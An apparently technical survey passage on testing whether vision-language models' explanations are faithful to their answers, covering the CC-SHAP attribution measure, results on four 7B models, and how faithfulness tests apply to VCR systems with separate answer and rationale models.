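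They prefer a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a result fairly among its contributors. The Shapley value of a word or image region is the average change in the output's probability when that part is added to every possible combination of the others.

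In an invented case with only two parts, the picture and the question, the answer "late" has a probability of 25% with neither, 45% with the picture alone, 35% with the question alone and 75% with both. Adding the picture raises the probability by 20 points without the question and by 40 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 30 points. For the question, the increases are 10 and 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the full rise of 50 points.

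An explanation has many words, so each input part $j$ has a value $\phi_j^t$ for every output word $t$. Parcalabescu and Frank rescale these values and average them over the $T$ output words:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad \phi_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} r_j^t$$

They do this for both the answer and the explanation, then compare the two lists. A score of 1 means the contributions are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are exact opposites.

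They tested four open models with seven billion parameters each, usually on 100 examples per dataset. On ordinary questions about photographs, text accounted for 85–97% of the contributions to answers. Pictures contributed 1 to 30 points more to explanations than to answers, and the difference was larger when the model explained before answering. On multiple-choice questions about captions, three of the models had negative scores, while the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, had positive ones.

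It is troubling if a model answers mostly from the text and then uses the picture to explain its answer. But some extra use of the picture is reasonable in an explanation. A glance at the scene can be enough to answer "late", while a sentence about the chair has to describe the chair correctly. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that nobody can say how high the score should be. Even a high score wouldn't show that the explanation is faithful, because of cases like the expensive watch.

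### Applying the tests to a VCR system

We can learn something from applying these tests to a system with separate answer and rationale models. But in the standard design, neither model receives the other's output, so some of the results are known in advance.

| Test | Version for a two-part VCR system | What separation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Give a hint to the answering model only | The answer may change, but the rationale stays the same |
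| Stated rule | Replace the rationale model with one that writes, and ask it for rules | The answers follow the rules only where both models learned the same pattern |
| Edited rationale | Swap the rationale and run the answering model again | The answer never changes |
| Edited evidence | Remove an object that the gold rationale mentions | One model often changes its choice while the other doesn't |
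| Input attribution | Compare the words and objects behind the two choices | The match is no better than with some other answering model |

The results of the planted-hint and edited-rationale tests follow from how the models are connected, so neither test needs to be run. In Zaman and Srivastava's terms, the indirect effect through the rationale is exactly zero. This would be true even if the answering model reasoned perfectly, so failing these tests doesn't show whether it uses shortcuts. None of the four rationales could mention a planted hint, because people wrote them about the original pictures.

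Editing in the other direction, by changing the answer that the rationale model receives and seeing whether it chooses a different rationale, is more informative. Ayyubi and colleagues' experiment with random answers suggests that it often would. The VCR leaderboard collects predictions for all four possible answers, and these could show how often a new answer leads to a new rationale.

Researchers can test any VCR system by removing evidence from the picture. They could paint out the bank vault in the robbery scene, for example, and record whether each model changes its choice. If the rationale model no longer chooses the rationale about the vault, but the answering model still answers "bank robbers" with the same confidence, the vault was probably not the reason for that answer. The researchers would also need to remove some irrelevant objects for comparison, because any change to a picture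 can affect a network's output.

Input attribution needs a baseline, because two models trained on the same pictures will agree to some extent anyway. One solution is to train several answering models from different starting points and compare each with the same rationale model. The answering model originally paired with the rationale model should match it better than the others do if the coupling between them works, but no better if the two were trained separately, because then nothing connects them. Li and colleagues ran an early version of this test on VCR and found little overlap in attention between separately trained models, but their comparison lacked this control and relied on attention weights.

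Ambsdorf planned a fuller attribution test on VCR but dropped the dataset because his copy of e-UG, which combines UNITER with GPT-2, answered only 35.1% of VCR questions correctly, compared with the published 69.8%. On his other two datasets, he also trained an explainer that received the question and the predicted answer but nothing from inside the answering model. This is close to the VCR design, except that the explainer received the system's own answer. On automatic measures, its explanations scored about as well as the full model's, with 19.2 for both on e-SNLI-VE and 21.6 against 20.6 on VQA-X.

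The explainer without access sometimes wrote worse explanations. One task was to judge, from a picture of a man on a horse, the claim that a person was ordering an omelette at a diner. The full model wrote that a person can't ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time. The explainer without access wrote that a person can't be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time. Automatic scores didn't reflect the loss of access, so a good explanation score is no evidence that an explainer has access.

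*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) reports a more favourable result for a system that produces answers and explanations together. The system passed both of Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests, one with added noise and one with hidden input, on all of the paper's datasets, which probably include VCR. Two separately trained models could also pass these tests, so running them on VCR would require such a pair for comparison.
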